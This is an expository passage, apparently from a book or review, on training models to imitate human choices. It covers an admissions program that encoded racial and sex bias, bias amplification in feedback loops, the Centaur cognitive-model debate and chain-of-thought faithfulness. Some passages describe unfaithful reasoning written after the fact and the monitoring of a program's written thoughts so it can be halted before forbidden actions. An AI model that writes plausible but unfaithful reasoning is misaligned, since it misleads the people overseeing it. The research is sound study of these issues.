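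The calculation with the two groups of chess players suggests that when a model writes code, rare slips such as mistyped variable names should mostly disappear at low temperature. But if most programmers forget to check whether a file is empty, a model that imitates them will probably leave out the check too, and a low temperature will make it do so more consistently. Developers can train the model on outcomes by running its code, but this corrects only the bugs that their tests detect.

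### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applicants. He was one of the assessors who read about 2,500 written applications a year and rejected three quarters of them without an interview. About 70% of interviewed applicants received an offer, so the first round decided most people's chances. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how Franglen studied the way he and his colleagues chose, and designed the program to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped the program would treat applicants more consistently than people did.

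Franglen adjusted the program until 1979, when both the program and the assessors graded that year's applicants. Their grades agreed 90–95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. Staff who reviewed the program noticed that it gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only a marginal effect.

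In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. The school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures, according to *St. George's medical school* (1988) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. According to the *British Medical Journal* editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three of them.

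The editorial stressed that the program introduced no new bias but reflected what the assessors were already doing. Franglen's test could not have revealed the problem, because it counted agreement with a biased assessor as a success. Even a comparison with fair assessors might have missed it, because 60 applicants out of 2,000 is 3%, less than the 5–10% disagreement the school was willing to accept.

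Franglen wrote the rules by hand, so this was not behaviour cloning in the modern sense, but he judged the program the same way, by how well it matched people. The consistency he wanted may have made things worse for some applicants, because a tired assessor might overlook a surname, while the program applied its deductions every time. Nobody published the figures needed to check whether the program rejected more women and minority applicants than the assessors had, so the case shows that a bias persisted but not that it grew.

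The program made the bias easier to prove. St George's admitted a higher proportion of students with non-European names than most London medical schools (12%, compared with 5% at Westminster), which the editorial presented as a worrying sign about the other schools. But according to IEEE Spectrum, investigators had concrete evidence at St George's because the lower scores were written into the program. A neural network trained on the same decisions could have the same bias without containing any rule an investigator could read.

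### How a small bias grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to a model and back to people. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

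The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on the participants' 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups of faces as "more sad".

Sharpening can explain the growth, because the network gives its most probable answer instead of sampling. As an invented example, suppose that 35 groups out of 100 are clearly sad and people call them sad 80% of the time, 35 are clearly happy and people call them sad 20% of the time, and 30 are hard to judge and people call them sad 60% of the time. People then answer "more sad" 28 + 7 + 18 = 53 times. A network that always gives the most common answer will answer "more sad" for all 35 clearly sad groups and all 30 hard ones, 65 in total. Because the question has only two answers, wrong answers about a group are all the same, and even a small majority among people determines the network's answer for every hard group.

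If this explanation is right, the bias should grow more when the training answers are noisier. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on four sets of answers:

| Training answers | Accuracy of the answers | Excess of "more sad" in the answers | Excess of "more sad" from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, with a few switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
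| Participants' own | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last row, the faces contain no information about the answers, so the best guess is always the slightly more common answer, and the network predicted "more sad" every time. In the second row, the faces almost always determine the answer, so the same 3-point bias did not grow.

Fifty new participants then worked with the network that had been trained on people's answers. On each trial, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time. Their initial answers also shifted, from "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the network to 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last.

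The bias did not grow in a chain made up only of people. One group of participants studied the original answers and then judged new faces, calling 54.8% of them more sad, which was not significantly different from the original 53%. Another group then worked with those people's answers, and its bias did not grow either. Participants changed their answer only 11% of the time when another person disagreed with them.

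People's opinion of AI accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, participants reached 55.3% in the last block. When they presented a person's answers as an AI's, participants reached 54.6%. Both figures are lower than the 61.4% participants reached when the answers came from an AI and they knew it.

The influence can also reduce errors. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots was going to the right. Working with an accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with a program biased to the right raised their estimates. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the measured influence of the two programs was equal.

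These are short laboratory tasks, and most people have no strong views about the answers, so the effect may be smaller when people know a subject well. Glickman and Sharot also did not retrain the network on the last group's answers, so they tested only one round of the loop.

### When a model's choices enter the next log

A shop's log may record a purchase in the same way whether a customer chose the product or an assistant chose it for them. If developers train the next assistant on that log, it learns partly from its predecessor. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, describe the process for a program that labels photographs:

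1. Developers train a first model on labels that people wrote.
2. Some people continue to label their own photographs, while others accept the model's labels.
3. Both kinds of label go online, and developers collect them without knowing which is which.
4. Developers train a new model on the larger collection, and the process repeats.

The earlier example of a page with three products shows what sharpening does in such a loop. People choose products A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Suppose that each assistant uses a temperature of 0.5 and that each new assistant learns only from the latest log. The table shows product A's share of that log:

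| Log | Every choice comes from the assistant | Half the choices still come from people |
|---|---|---|
| First log (people only) | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 78% | 69% |
| Third | 94% | 74% |
| Fourth | 99.6% | 76% |
| After many rounds | 100% | 77% |

B and C disappear from the first column, even though nobody's taste has changed. In the second column, people's own choices stop A's share from rising above 77%, although by then the assistant picks A about 95% of the time. An assistant that sampled at a temperature of 1 would keep A at 60% in both columns, apart from chance variation.

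Taori and Hashimoto prove a general limit on this growth. Suppose that each round adds m labels from people and k from the model, and that a newly trained model is never more biased than its training data by more than δ. The total growth in bias, however many rounds there are, is then at most

δ × (m + k) / m.

The limit is five times δ if 80% of new labels come from the model, and twice δ if half do. If people add no new labels, there is no limit. The proof assumes that the model does not affect which photographs people take and that δ does not increase as the collection grows.

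In experiments, the growth of errors ranged from almost none to nearly complete. Taori and Hashimoto trained a model to recognise animals and objects in pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The pictures usually determined the answer, as they did when Glickman and Sharot used nearly correct labels.

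A second program classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. For activities such as cooking, where 70% of the labels in the data were "woman", the initial model answered "woman" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% if the model supplied 80% of new labels, and to 95% if it supplied half. For activities where most labels were "man", the bias towards "man" grew.

For text, the method of choosing words made a large difference. When a small language model mostly sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 after 13 rounds. With a method that searches for the most probable wording, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. The same search method made the text less toxic, because the first model was already less toxic than its training data. Feedback strengthens whatever tendency the model adds, whether or not it is an error.

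A recommender system adds another problem, because it also decides what people see. Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, simulated a system that shows people the items it expects them to like and learns from their responses. If it wrongly gives an item a low score, people never see the item and the next log contains nothing to correct the score. The system gave scores below 50% to 4% of the items people would have liked in one simulation, and to 75% in another that used real ratings. Showing items at random would give the system a chance to discover these mistakes, but people would also see more things they do not want.

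Developers can limit feedback by recording which entries came from a model and leaving them out of later training. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers put hidden marks in machine translations so that their system would not learn from its own output. Such marks cannot identify everything a model has influenced. The participants who worked with Glickman and Sharot's network gave their first answers themselves, so a log would correctly record those answers as human even though they contained bias picked up from the machine.

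## Does predicting human choices mean reasoning like a human?

People might find a behaviour model easier to understand if it made decisions the way they do, because they could use what they know about one another to anticipate it. Accurate predictions are not enough to show this. Suppose that a commuter cycles to work on dry days and takes the bus when it rains. Evidence that a model decides as the commuter does can come at four levels, each harder to establish than the last:

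1. The model makes the same choices. On most days, it correctly predicts whether the commuter will cycle.
2. It uses the same information. Its predictions depend on the weather, and not just on what the commuter did the day before.
3. It responds to changed conditions in the same way. If the bus fare doubles, its predictions shift as the commuter's choices do.
4. It goes through the same internal steps. If the commuter weighs getting wet against paying the fare, so does the model.

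If a commuter's daily choice depends on the weather, and wet and dry spells last for weeks, a rule that repeats yesterday's choice will predict today's very well but have nothing else in common with the commuter.

### How Centaur learned to predict choices

Much of the recent argument concerns Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They turned the 160 experiments, which cover 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, into text. Each text contains one participant's whole session, with the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, participants learned which trees grow well in which garden, so each line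 describes a tree, whether the participant planted it, and the resulting points.

The team trained the model by behaviour cloning with the log loss. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They counted the loss only on the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict choices rather than the wording of the instructions.

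Binz and colleagues then compared Centaur with Llama and with specialised cognitive models, formulas psychologists have written for particular kinds of task. The table shows the average loss per choice, where lower is better. Losses are comparable only within a row, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
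| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 means that it typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments compared.

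The team concluded that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They presented a unified theory of cognition as a next step, not something Centaur already provides.

The evidence that Centaur makes the same choices as people is strong, although the specialised models it was compared with were at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted those models with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit them to each person separately. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) adds that the comparison left out models built with ACT-R and Soar, two general frameworks for simulating human thought developed over decades.

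### Removing the instructions and hiding the task

If Centaur makes decisions the way participants do, it should do badly when the text no longer describes the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it still beat specialised models without any description of the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models without the history of choices. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

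Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. They altered the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose the key J every time. Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four tasks, because it ignored the order and kept predicting the participant.
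- They removed everything except the choices. Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical clues. However, Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the information they removed.

The false instruction to press J is a weak test of understanding because the text below it showed a participant who had also pressed other keys. A person asked to predict that participant's next key would ignore the instruction too. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares Centaur's task to finishing a story about someone in an experiment, which is different from taking part in one. On this account, ignoring the instruction makes for good prediction,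 but it also shows that Centaur is not doing what a participant does.

The test with only the choices has a different problem, because the choices themselves contain information about the task. If someone tries two slot machines and then plays the second ten times in a row, the second machine has probably been paying out.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information from the text in stages, using eight models and 27 experiments. In the third row of the table below, for example, the text reports that the participant saw "a shape" instead of a small white triangle. They measured how much of what a model had learned survived each change:

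retention = (chance loss − loss with altered text) / (chance loss − loss with full text).

With two options, random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If a model's loss is 0.45 with the full text and 0.49 without the instructions, it retains about 84% of its advantage over guessing. A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing.

| Text given to the model | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
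| Instructions removed | 84% |
| Same layout, but what participants saw and the results they got replaced by vague words | −12% |
| Choices only, with a brief statement of the options | −26% |

Hiding the content of what participants saw and were told about their results accounts for 75.7% of the fall from 100% to −26%. Removing the instructions accounts for 12.5%, and removing the remaining layout accounts for the rest. Choice history alone therefore does not explain how well these models predict people.

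Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, participants picked the odd one out of three objects. Each set of objects was independent of the others, and shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In the other, participants chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions.

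The two sets of tests mostly agree. In both, the models did well without instructions. Oh and Gobet accept that choice history was enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but found that it was not enough on average across their 27 experiments. Liu and Ding asked whether Centaur could beat specialised models, whereas Oh and Gobet measured how much accuracy it lost. Centaur can lose much of its accuracy and still beat the specialised models.

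Oh and Gobet's wider range of experiments makes it hard to defend the strong claim that such models ignore the task. But their models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the 75.7% figure was not measured on Centaur. The figure may also exaggerate how much the models rely on the hidden content. A model that only lacked information could guess and score about chance, so a score below chance suggests that the unfamiliar wording misled these models. Training new models on the altered text would show how well the remaining content predicts choices.

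The results support the view that these models use much of the information participants used. One clear difference is that participants have only the instructions before the first trial, while a model can often work out the task from the trials that follow.

### When the model acts alone

Centaur, like the shopping models, was scored on predicting one choice at a time from the real person's history. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) instead had it make a series of choices and gave it the results of its own decisions.

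An example with two slot machines shows the difference between predicting a person's choices and reasoning like that person. For the first 50 plays, machine 1 pays out 80% of the time and machine 2 pays out 20% of the time, and then the odds reverse. Suppose a person plays machine 1 until play 53 and machine 2 from play 54 to play 100. A rule that repeats the person's last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 plays after the first. If the same rule chooses the machines itself, starting with machine 1, it never switches. The rule that copies the brake light in the driving example fails for the same reason.

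Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did. But when Centaur played alone, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched machines. Llama's play was closer to the expected pattern. The comparison data came from a simple learning formula rather than from people, but people do switch after such a reversal.

Two studies of Centaur reported results that seem to conflict on a second task. Participants make four instructed plays on two slot machines, then have either one or six free plays. With six plays left, people more often try the machine they know less about, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had let Centaur play this task on its own, and it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not change with the number of remaining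 plays as people's did.

Both findings can be true, because two players can earn the same total while exploring at different times. The second finding matters more for anyone using Centaur to plan an experiment on exploration, because the task is meant to measure that change.

Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and have to notice when the rule changes. Centaur kept using the old rule, or stopped using the correct one, considerably more often than people did. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and behaving like them.

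Oh and Gobet's results suggest why success in new experiments is uneven. On familiar experiments, even a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, and the losses of the eight models they compared ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537. On 18 new experiments, the same models' losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did better. All fourteen models they trained on human choices beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones. Much of what the smaller models learned was therefore specific to the experiments they had seen. Centaur, which is larger, did well on the new tasks that Binz and colleagues chose but failed at card sorting.

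### Human limits and brain scans

People forget, get tired and need time to think, and psychologists learn a great deal from how these limits affect behaviour. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human thought and behaves very implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, its short-term memory and reaction times in their tests differed considerably from people's.

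Memory tests illustrate the problem. *CogBattery* (2026) compared people with 54 language models, although it does not concern Centaur specifically. The models were right 75% of the time when repeating nine items in order, and people 33%. When repeating three items backwards, the models were right 61% of the time and people 96%. The test did not measure how much the models could remember, because a language model rereads its text, including the items, for every prediction, while a participant has to remember what was on the screen.

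The two sides measured different things when they studied reaction times. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty about a choice to predict how long people took to make it, and this worked better than using the uncertainty of Llama or the specialised models. That is useful evidence about which choices people find hard. But as Orr and colleagues point out, when Centaur produces a reaction time itself, the number is just the next piece of predicted text, not a measure of how long any process took.

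Orr and colleagues also note that nobody has tested people on the text versions of the experiments that Centaur receives. In one experiment, people see colours on a screen and press a button quickly for one colour and do nothing for the other. Centaur gets sentences stating which colour appeared. If people behaved differently when reading those sentences, Centaur would be matching the behaviour of people who had done a different task.

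Brain scans seem to offer more direct evidence about internal steps. Binz and colleagues used the numbers inside Centaur to predict the brain activity of 94 people performing a decision task, and these predictions were more accurate than those from Llama. The improvement was much smaller for five people reading sentences.

This match does not show that Centaur works as a brain does. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for every person and brain region to connect Centaur's numbers to the scans. Orr and colleagues argue that the match may reflect the task itself, because both the brain and Centaur have to represent things like which option just paid out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested other language models on the same kind of task. These models had not been trained on the task and were only given a description of it to look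 up. Some of them predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and models without the special training could also match brain activity closely. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine's behaviour by a theory of human thought merely because the results are similar.

Another objection is that the training method could fit behaviour no human would show. Orr and colleagues give the examples of memories that get stronger over time and better recall for longer lists. A theory of memory rules these out, but the same training could reproduce them if they were in the data. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35%. This shows that Centaur had learned patterns specific to people, but not that its design would have prevented it from learning patterns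 people don't show.

Oh and Gobet's experiments answer one of the main criticisms of models like Centaur, but Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that these models are not theories of cognition, because they do not specify any mechanism that produces a choice. They recommend using the models to estimate the noise ceiling instead. If a model predicts people much better than a psychologist's theory does, the theory has missed some predictable behaviour.

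### A beginner's blunder without a beginner's reason

Chess allows a more detailed look inside a model, because a program can check every fact about the board. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that predicts the moves of a player at whatever skill rating the user sets.

The team collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but the best move at higher ones. For example, the blunder might leave a bishop where the opponent can take it. At the low rating, the network may not represent the threat to the bishop, or it may represent the threat but predict the blunder anyway.

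Jiao and colleagues tested the first explanation with probes, which are simple programs that each learn to read one fact from the numbers inside a network. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, at each of 11 rating settings. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and accuracy on a given concept typically varied by about half a percentage point between settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others. Maia-2 therefore still contained information about the threats when it predicted a beginner's blunder.

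They then tested whether that information was enough to find the better move. They kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained only its output layer, which turns the internal numbers into a choice of move. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions where that concept mattered. In another test, they left the network's parameters alone and amplified internal signals associated with the concept. The table shows how often Maia-2 then chose the best move in new positions:

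| Rating setting | Original | Signals amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying randomly chosen signals raised the lowest score to only 16.3%. An output layer trained only at the highest rating setting reached 80.0% at the lowest setting, so the improvement did not depend on training at the beginner settings.

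A model can therefore copy a blunder without copying its human cause. A beginner may lose the bishop because they did not notice the threat. Maia-2 can predict the same move even when the threat is easy to read from its internal activations, because the log loss depends only on the probability it gives the move, however it arrives at that probability. Maia-2 also uses the same parameters to predict the moves of strong and weak players. Such a network can work efficiently by computing the threats every time and using the player's rating to adjust how they affect the predicted move.

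A chess tutor could use Maia-2 to predict which mistake a pupil will make, but the network's internal state would not show whether the pupil had missed the threat, miscalculated the reply or rushed. Jiao and colleagues make the same point about simulated students in general. They also note that a model's weak performance under one setting can hide what it can do under another.

The probes leave several things open:

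- They show that a fact can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it. The retraining and amplification experiments are better evidence of that.
- They cover facts about the current position. A beginner setting could still weaken the network's ability to plan several moves ahead.
- They reveal nothing about what human beginners notice. Some beginners may see a threat and forget it a moment later.

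The 82.8% comes from output layers that were each trained and tested on positions where one known concept mattered, which amounts to a hint that no player receives. On positions involving other concepts, these layers did worse than the original at all but the lowest settings. The experiment shows that the information needed for better moves was available, but not that one small change would turn the beginner setting into a strong player. Jiao and colleagues also say they have not ruled out other ways the rating affects play.

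### Models of choice that people can read

Instead of looking for human reasoning inside a large network, researchers can use learning programs to find a short rule that people can read. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product as good or bad, and some experts were more reliable than others. The search went as follows:

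1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.
2. They turned this suggestion into a formula. It fitted the choices better than the three rules in the original study, but worse than Centaur. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.
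3. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
4. They replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average of both considerations. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

Suppose, for example, that only the most reliable of four experts likes product A, while the two least reliable like product B. Counting ratings gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. Weighting the experts by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable, gives A 1 and B 0.375. The first formula uses only the count, because there is no tie. If the probability of choosing a product is proportional to exp(2 × its score), this formula predicts that 12% of people will choose A. Averaging the two scores equally gives A 1 and B about 1.19, and predicts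 that 41% will choose A.

This formula shows explicitly how much a reliable expert counts. But it comes from one experiment with fewer than 100 participants, and Binz and colleagues improved and scored it on the same people. It still needs a test on new participants.

Language models can also write such formulas as computer code. Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo, a method by Rmus and colleagues in which a language model is given examples of people's choices and, without further training, writes programs to explain them. These programs predicted choices as well as or better than both Centaur and the best models written by hand. A researcher can change one line of the code, such as the one that represents forgetting old results, and see what difference it makes.

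Another option is a very small recurrent network, which updates a set of stored numbers after each event and uses them to predict the next choice. If it stores only one or two numbers, a researcher can graph how each event changes them.

A standard learning formula, which Namazova and colleagues used to simulate their slot-machine players, shows what such a graph might reveal. After each play, the estimated value V of the chosen machine changes to

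V + α(r − V),

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α sets how fast the person learns. Suppose that α is 0.5 and the values of the two machines are 0.8 and 0.2. With the settings that Namazova and colleagues used, the player chooses the first machine 82% of the time. After one loss its value falls to 0.4 and the player chooses it 62% of the time. After a second loss the values are equal, so the player chooses each machine half the time.

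On a graph of the new value against the old one, this formula gives two parallel straight lines, one for wins and one for losses. A small network does not have to follow the formula, because it learns the shape of the lines from people's choices. A flatter line for losses, for example, would mean that losses erase more of what the player had learned than wins do.

A readable rule can also be wrong, and several rules may fit the same choices, but each makes specific predictions that a new experiment can contradict. If people stopped trusting the reliable expert after one bad recommendation, the product formula would fail, and researchers would know which part to change. Orr and colleagues ask what anyone would learn from a similar failure by Centaur, which could come from its data, its training or any of its 70 billion parameters. So far, though, short rules work best in experiments where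 only a few quantities matter, such as four ratings or the results of two machines, while a shopping page or a chess position contains many more.

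## Does human-style written reasoning explain what the model does?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and much of it reads like a person thinking on paper. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer or action. Reasoning can sound sensible without being faithful. For example, a shopping model could write that it is looking for a well-reviewed jacket and then click on one only because it was at the top of the page.

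### Where the reasons come from

Most logs don't record why users acted, so developers who want to train a model on users' reasons have to get them elsewhere. They can record people thinking aloud as they act, which Lu and colleagues did with some real shoppers. They can also ask people why they did something just after they do it, as Wang and colleagues did with the pop-ups in OPeRA. This produces little data. The 604 reasons in OPeRA cover about 2% of recorded actions, and only 207 remain in the filtered version.

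A language model can supply reasons for a whole log. Lu and colleagues did this for the Amazon shopping data by showing Claude 3.5 Sonnet each action and then asking for the reason. For a click on the filter "4 stars and up", a typical reason would be that the shopper wants comfortable clothing and is looking for high ratings. But the real shopper might have clicked the filter out of habit or by mistake.

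*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses nearly the same method to produce unfaithful reasoning on purpose. It gives a model the correct answer and asks for clear, convincing steps that lead to it. The model writes this reasoning after the fact, just as Claude had to justify actions that had already happened. If Claude gives a sensible motive for a stray click, the mistake stays in the log, with a reason that makes it look deliberate.

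Lu and colleagues do not present these reasons as the shoppers' own thoughts, but they say that the reasons give insight into the model's thinking and make it more transparent. These positions are compatible because the claim about transparency concerns the model trained on the reasons, not the shoppers. The model writes a reason before choosing an action, so that reason could influence its choice even if it is unrelated to the shopper's own reason.

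Lu and colleagues did not test whether the written reasons explain what the model does. They acknowledge that they did not ask people whether the reasons helped them understand the model, or compare the reasons with those of real shoppers. They recommend training on real recordings of people thinking aloud if the goal is to understand why users act as they do.

### What a gain in accuracy shows

Adding Claude's reasons made the fine-tuned shopping models better at predicting actions. The gain was small for Qwen2.5-7B but large for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, which rose from 9.3% to 15.8%. As with Centaur, accuracy alone does not show how the model reaches its predictions.

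The gain may come from Claude knowing the action when it wrote the reason. Suppose it wrote "I want to narrow this down" for nearly every click on a filter and "I've seen enough" for nearly every departure. A model trained on these sentences would learn to predict the kind of action first and the exact button second, which may be easier than predicting both at once. The words "red" and "blue" could have the same effect if Claude used them as consistently, even though they don't explain the action.

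The extra text could also help by giving the model more computation before it chooses, or by passing on some of Claude's general knowledge about shopping. To separate these possibilities, researchers could swap the reasons among actions of the same kind, or replace them with code words, and retrain the model. If accuracy stayed the same, the details of each reason would not matter.

Lu and colleagues compared a model trained and tested with reasons to one trained and tested without them, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They note that a model trained to write a reason first is hard to test without one.

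### How well people explain their own choices

Replacing Claude's reasons with real shoppers' reasons would help only if people know why they act as they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't.

In a well-known experiment presented to passers-by as a consumer survey, 52 people looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether the position could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

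Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They suggest that people may have looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen most of the stockings. They also admit that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

Their explanation is that when people give a reason for a choice, they judge what would plausibly cause such a choice rather than look back at their own thinking. The weave of a stocking is a plausible reason to like it, unlike its place on the table. If this is right, an outsider who knows only the situation should give much the same reasons as the person who made the choice.

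Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. They asked women to read a job application from a would-be counsellor and to judge her in four ways. Different readers received different versions, which varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers then said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how much each fact would influence someone. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

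| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the facts' real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were right about what influenced their judgement of intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should count. For the other three judgements, their reports were almost useless as a guide to what had influenced them, yet outsiders gave similar answers. A language model that writes reasons for a shopper's clicks is like those outsiders. Its reasons could closely match what the shopper would have said and still be wrong about what caused the clicks.

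Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job-application study concluded that the readers had some access to how they made their judgements.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing, because people can introspect on the process of deciding but not on the causes that set it off. Someone could correctly report comparing the stockings for sheerness without knowing why the last pair seemed sheerer.

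Some newer evidence also supports people's accounts of how they make choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, as homes and films do, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers inferred each person's method from the choices and compared it with the description. Accuracy varied a lot between people, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

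These results are consistent with the stocking experiment, because Morris and colleagues asked about features that people knew they were comparing, while nobody thought the position of the stockings was relevant. Shoppers' reasons may therefore be a fair guide to how they weigh price against ratings, but a poor one to habits such as clicking on whatever is at the top of the page. Such habits are systematic errors, which a developer would most want the reasons to reveal.

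### Training on thoughts and actions together

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, propose that a program should learn to think as people do by copying what they say while they act. The training data could come from the millions of hours of online video in which people talk through what they are doing, such as playing a game. Thought cloning uses the words in these recordings as well as the actions, whereas behaviour cloning uses only the actions.

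Their program has two parts. At each step, the first part writes a thought, based on the program's instructions, what it has seen so far and its earlier thoughts. The second part chooses an action, based on the instructions, what it has seen and the new thought. Training minimises

total loss = Σ ( α log(1/P(thought)) + log(1/P(action, given the thought)) ),

where the sum runs over every step in the recordings, P is the probability that the program gives to what the demonstrator thought or did, and α sets how much the thoughts count. Hu and Clune set α to 2. Without the thoughts, only the usual loss for behaviour cloning remains.

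The idea was tested in BabyAI, a simple computer world of nine rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The program can see only a small area in front of it and has to follow written instructions, such as putting one object next to another. Some tasks take hundreds of steps.

The program trained on thoughts learned faster than one trained by behaviour cloning and completed more tasks by the end of training. It also did better than a program with almost the same design and number of parameters but not trained to copy the thoughts, so its size did not explain the advantage. Its lead over behaviour cloning grew as the tasks became longer and more complicated than those in the training data.

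Hu and Clune also measured how often the program's thoughts mentioned an action before the program took it, excluding ordinary movement. They almost always did, even on unfamiliar tasks, so the researchers could stop the program whenever a thought mentioned something forbidden. They tested three rules, which banned touching red items, picking up balls, and picking up the object the program had been told to fetch. Stopping the program prevented almost all violations without retraining.

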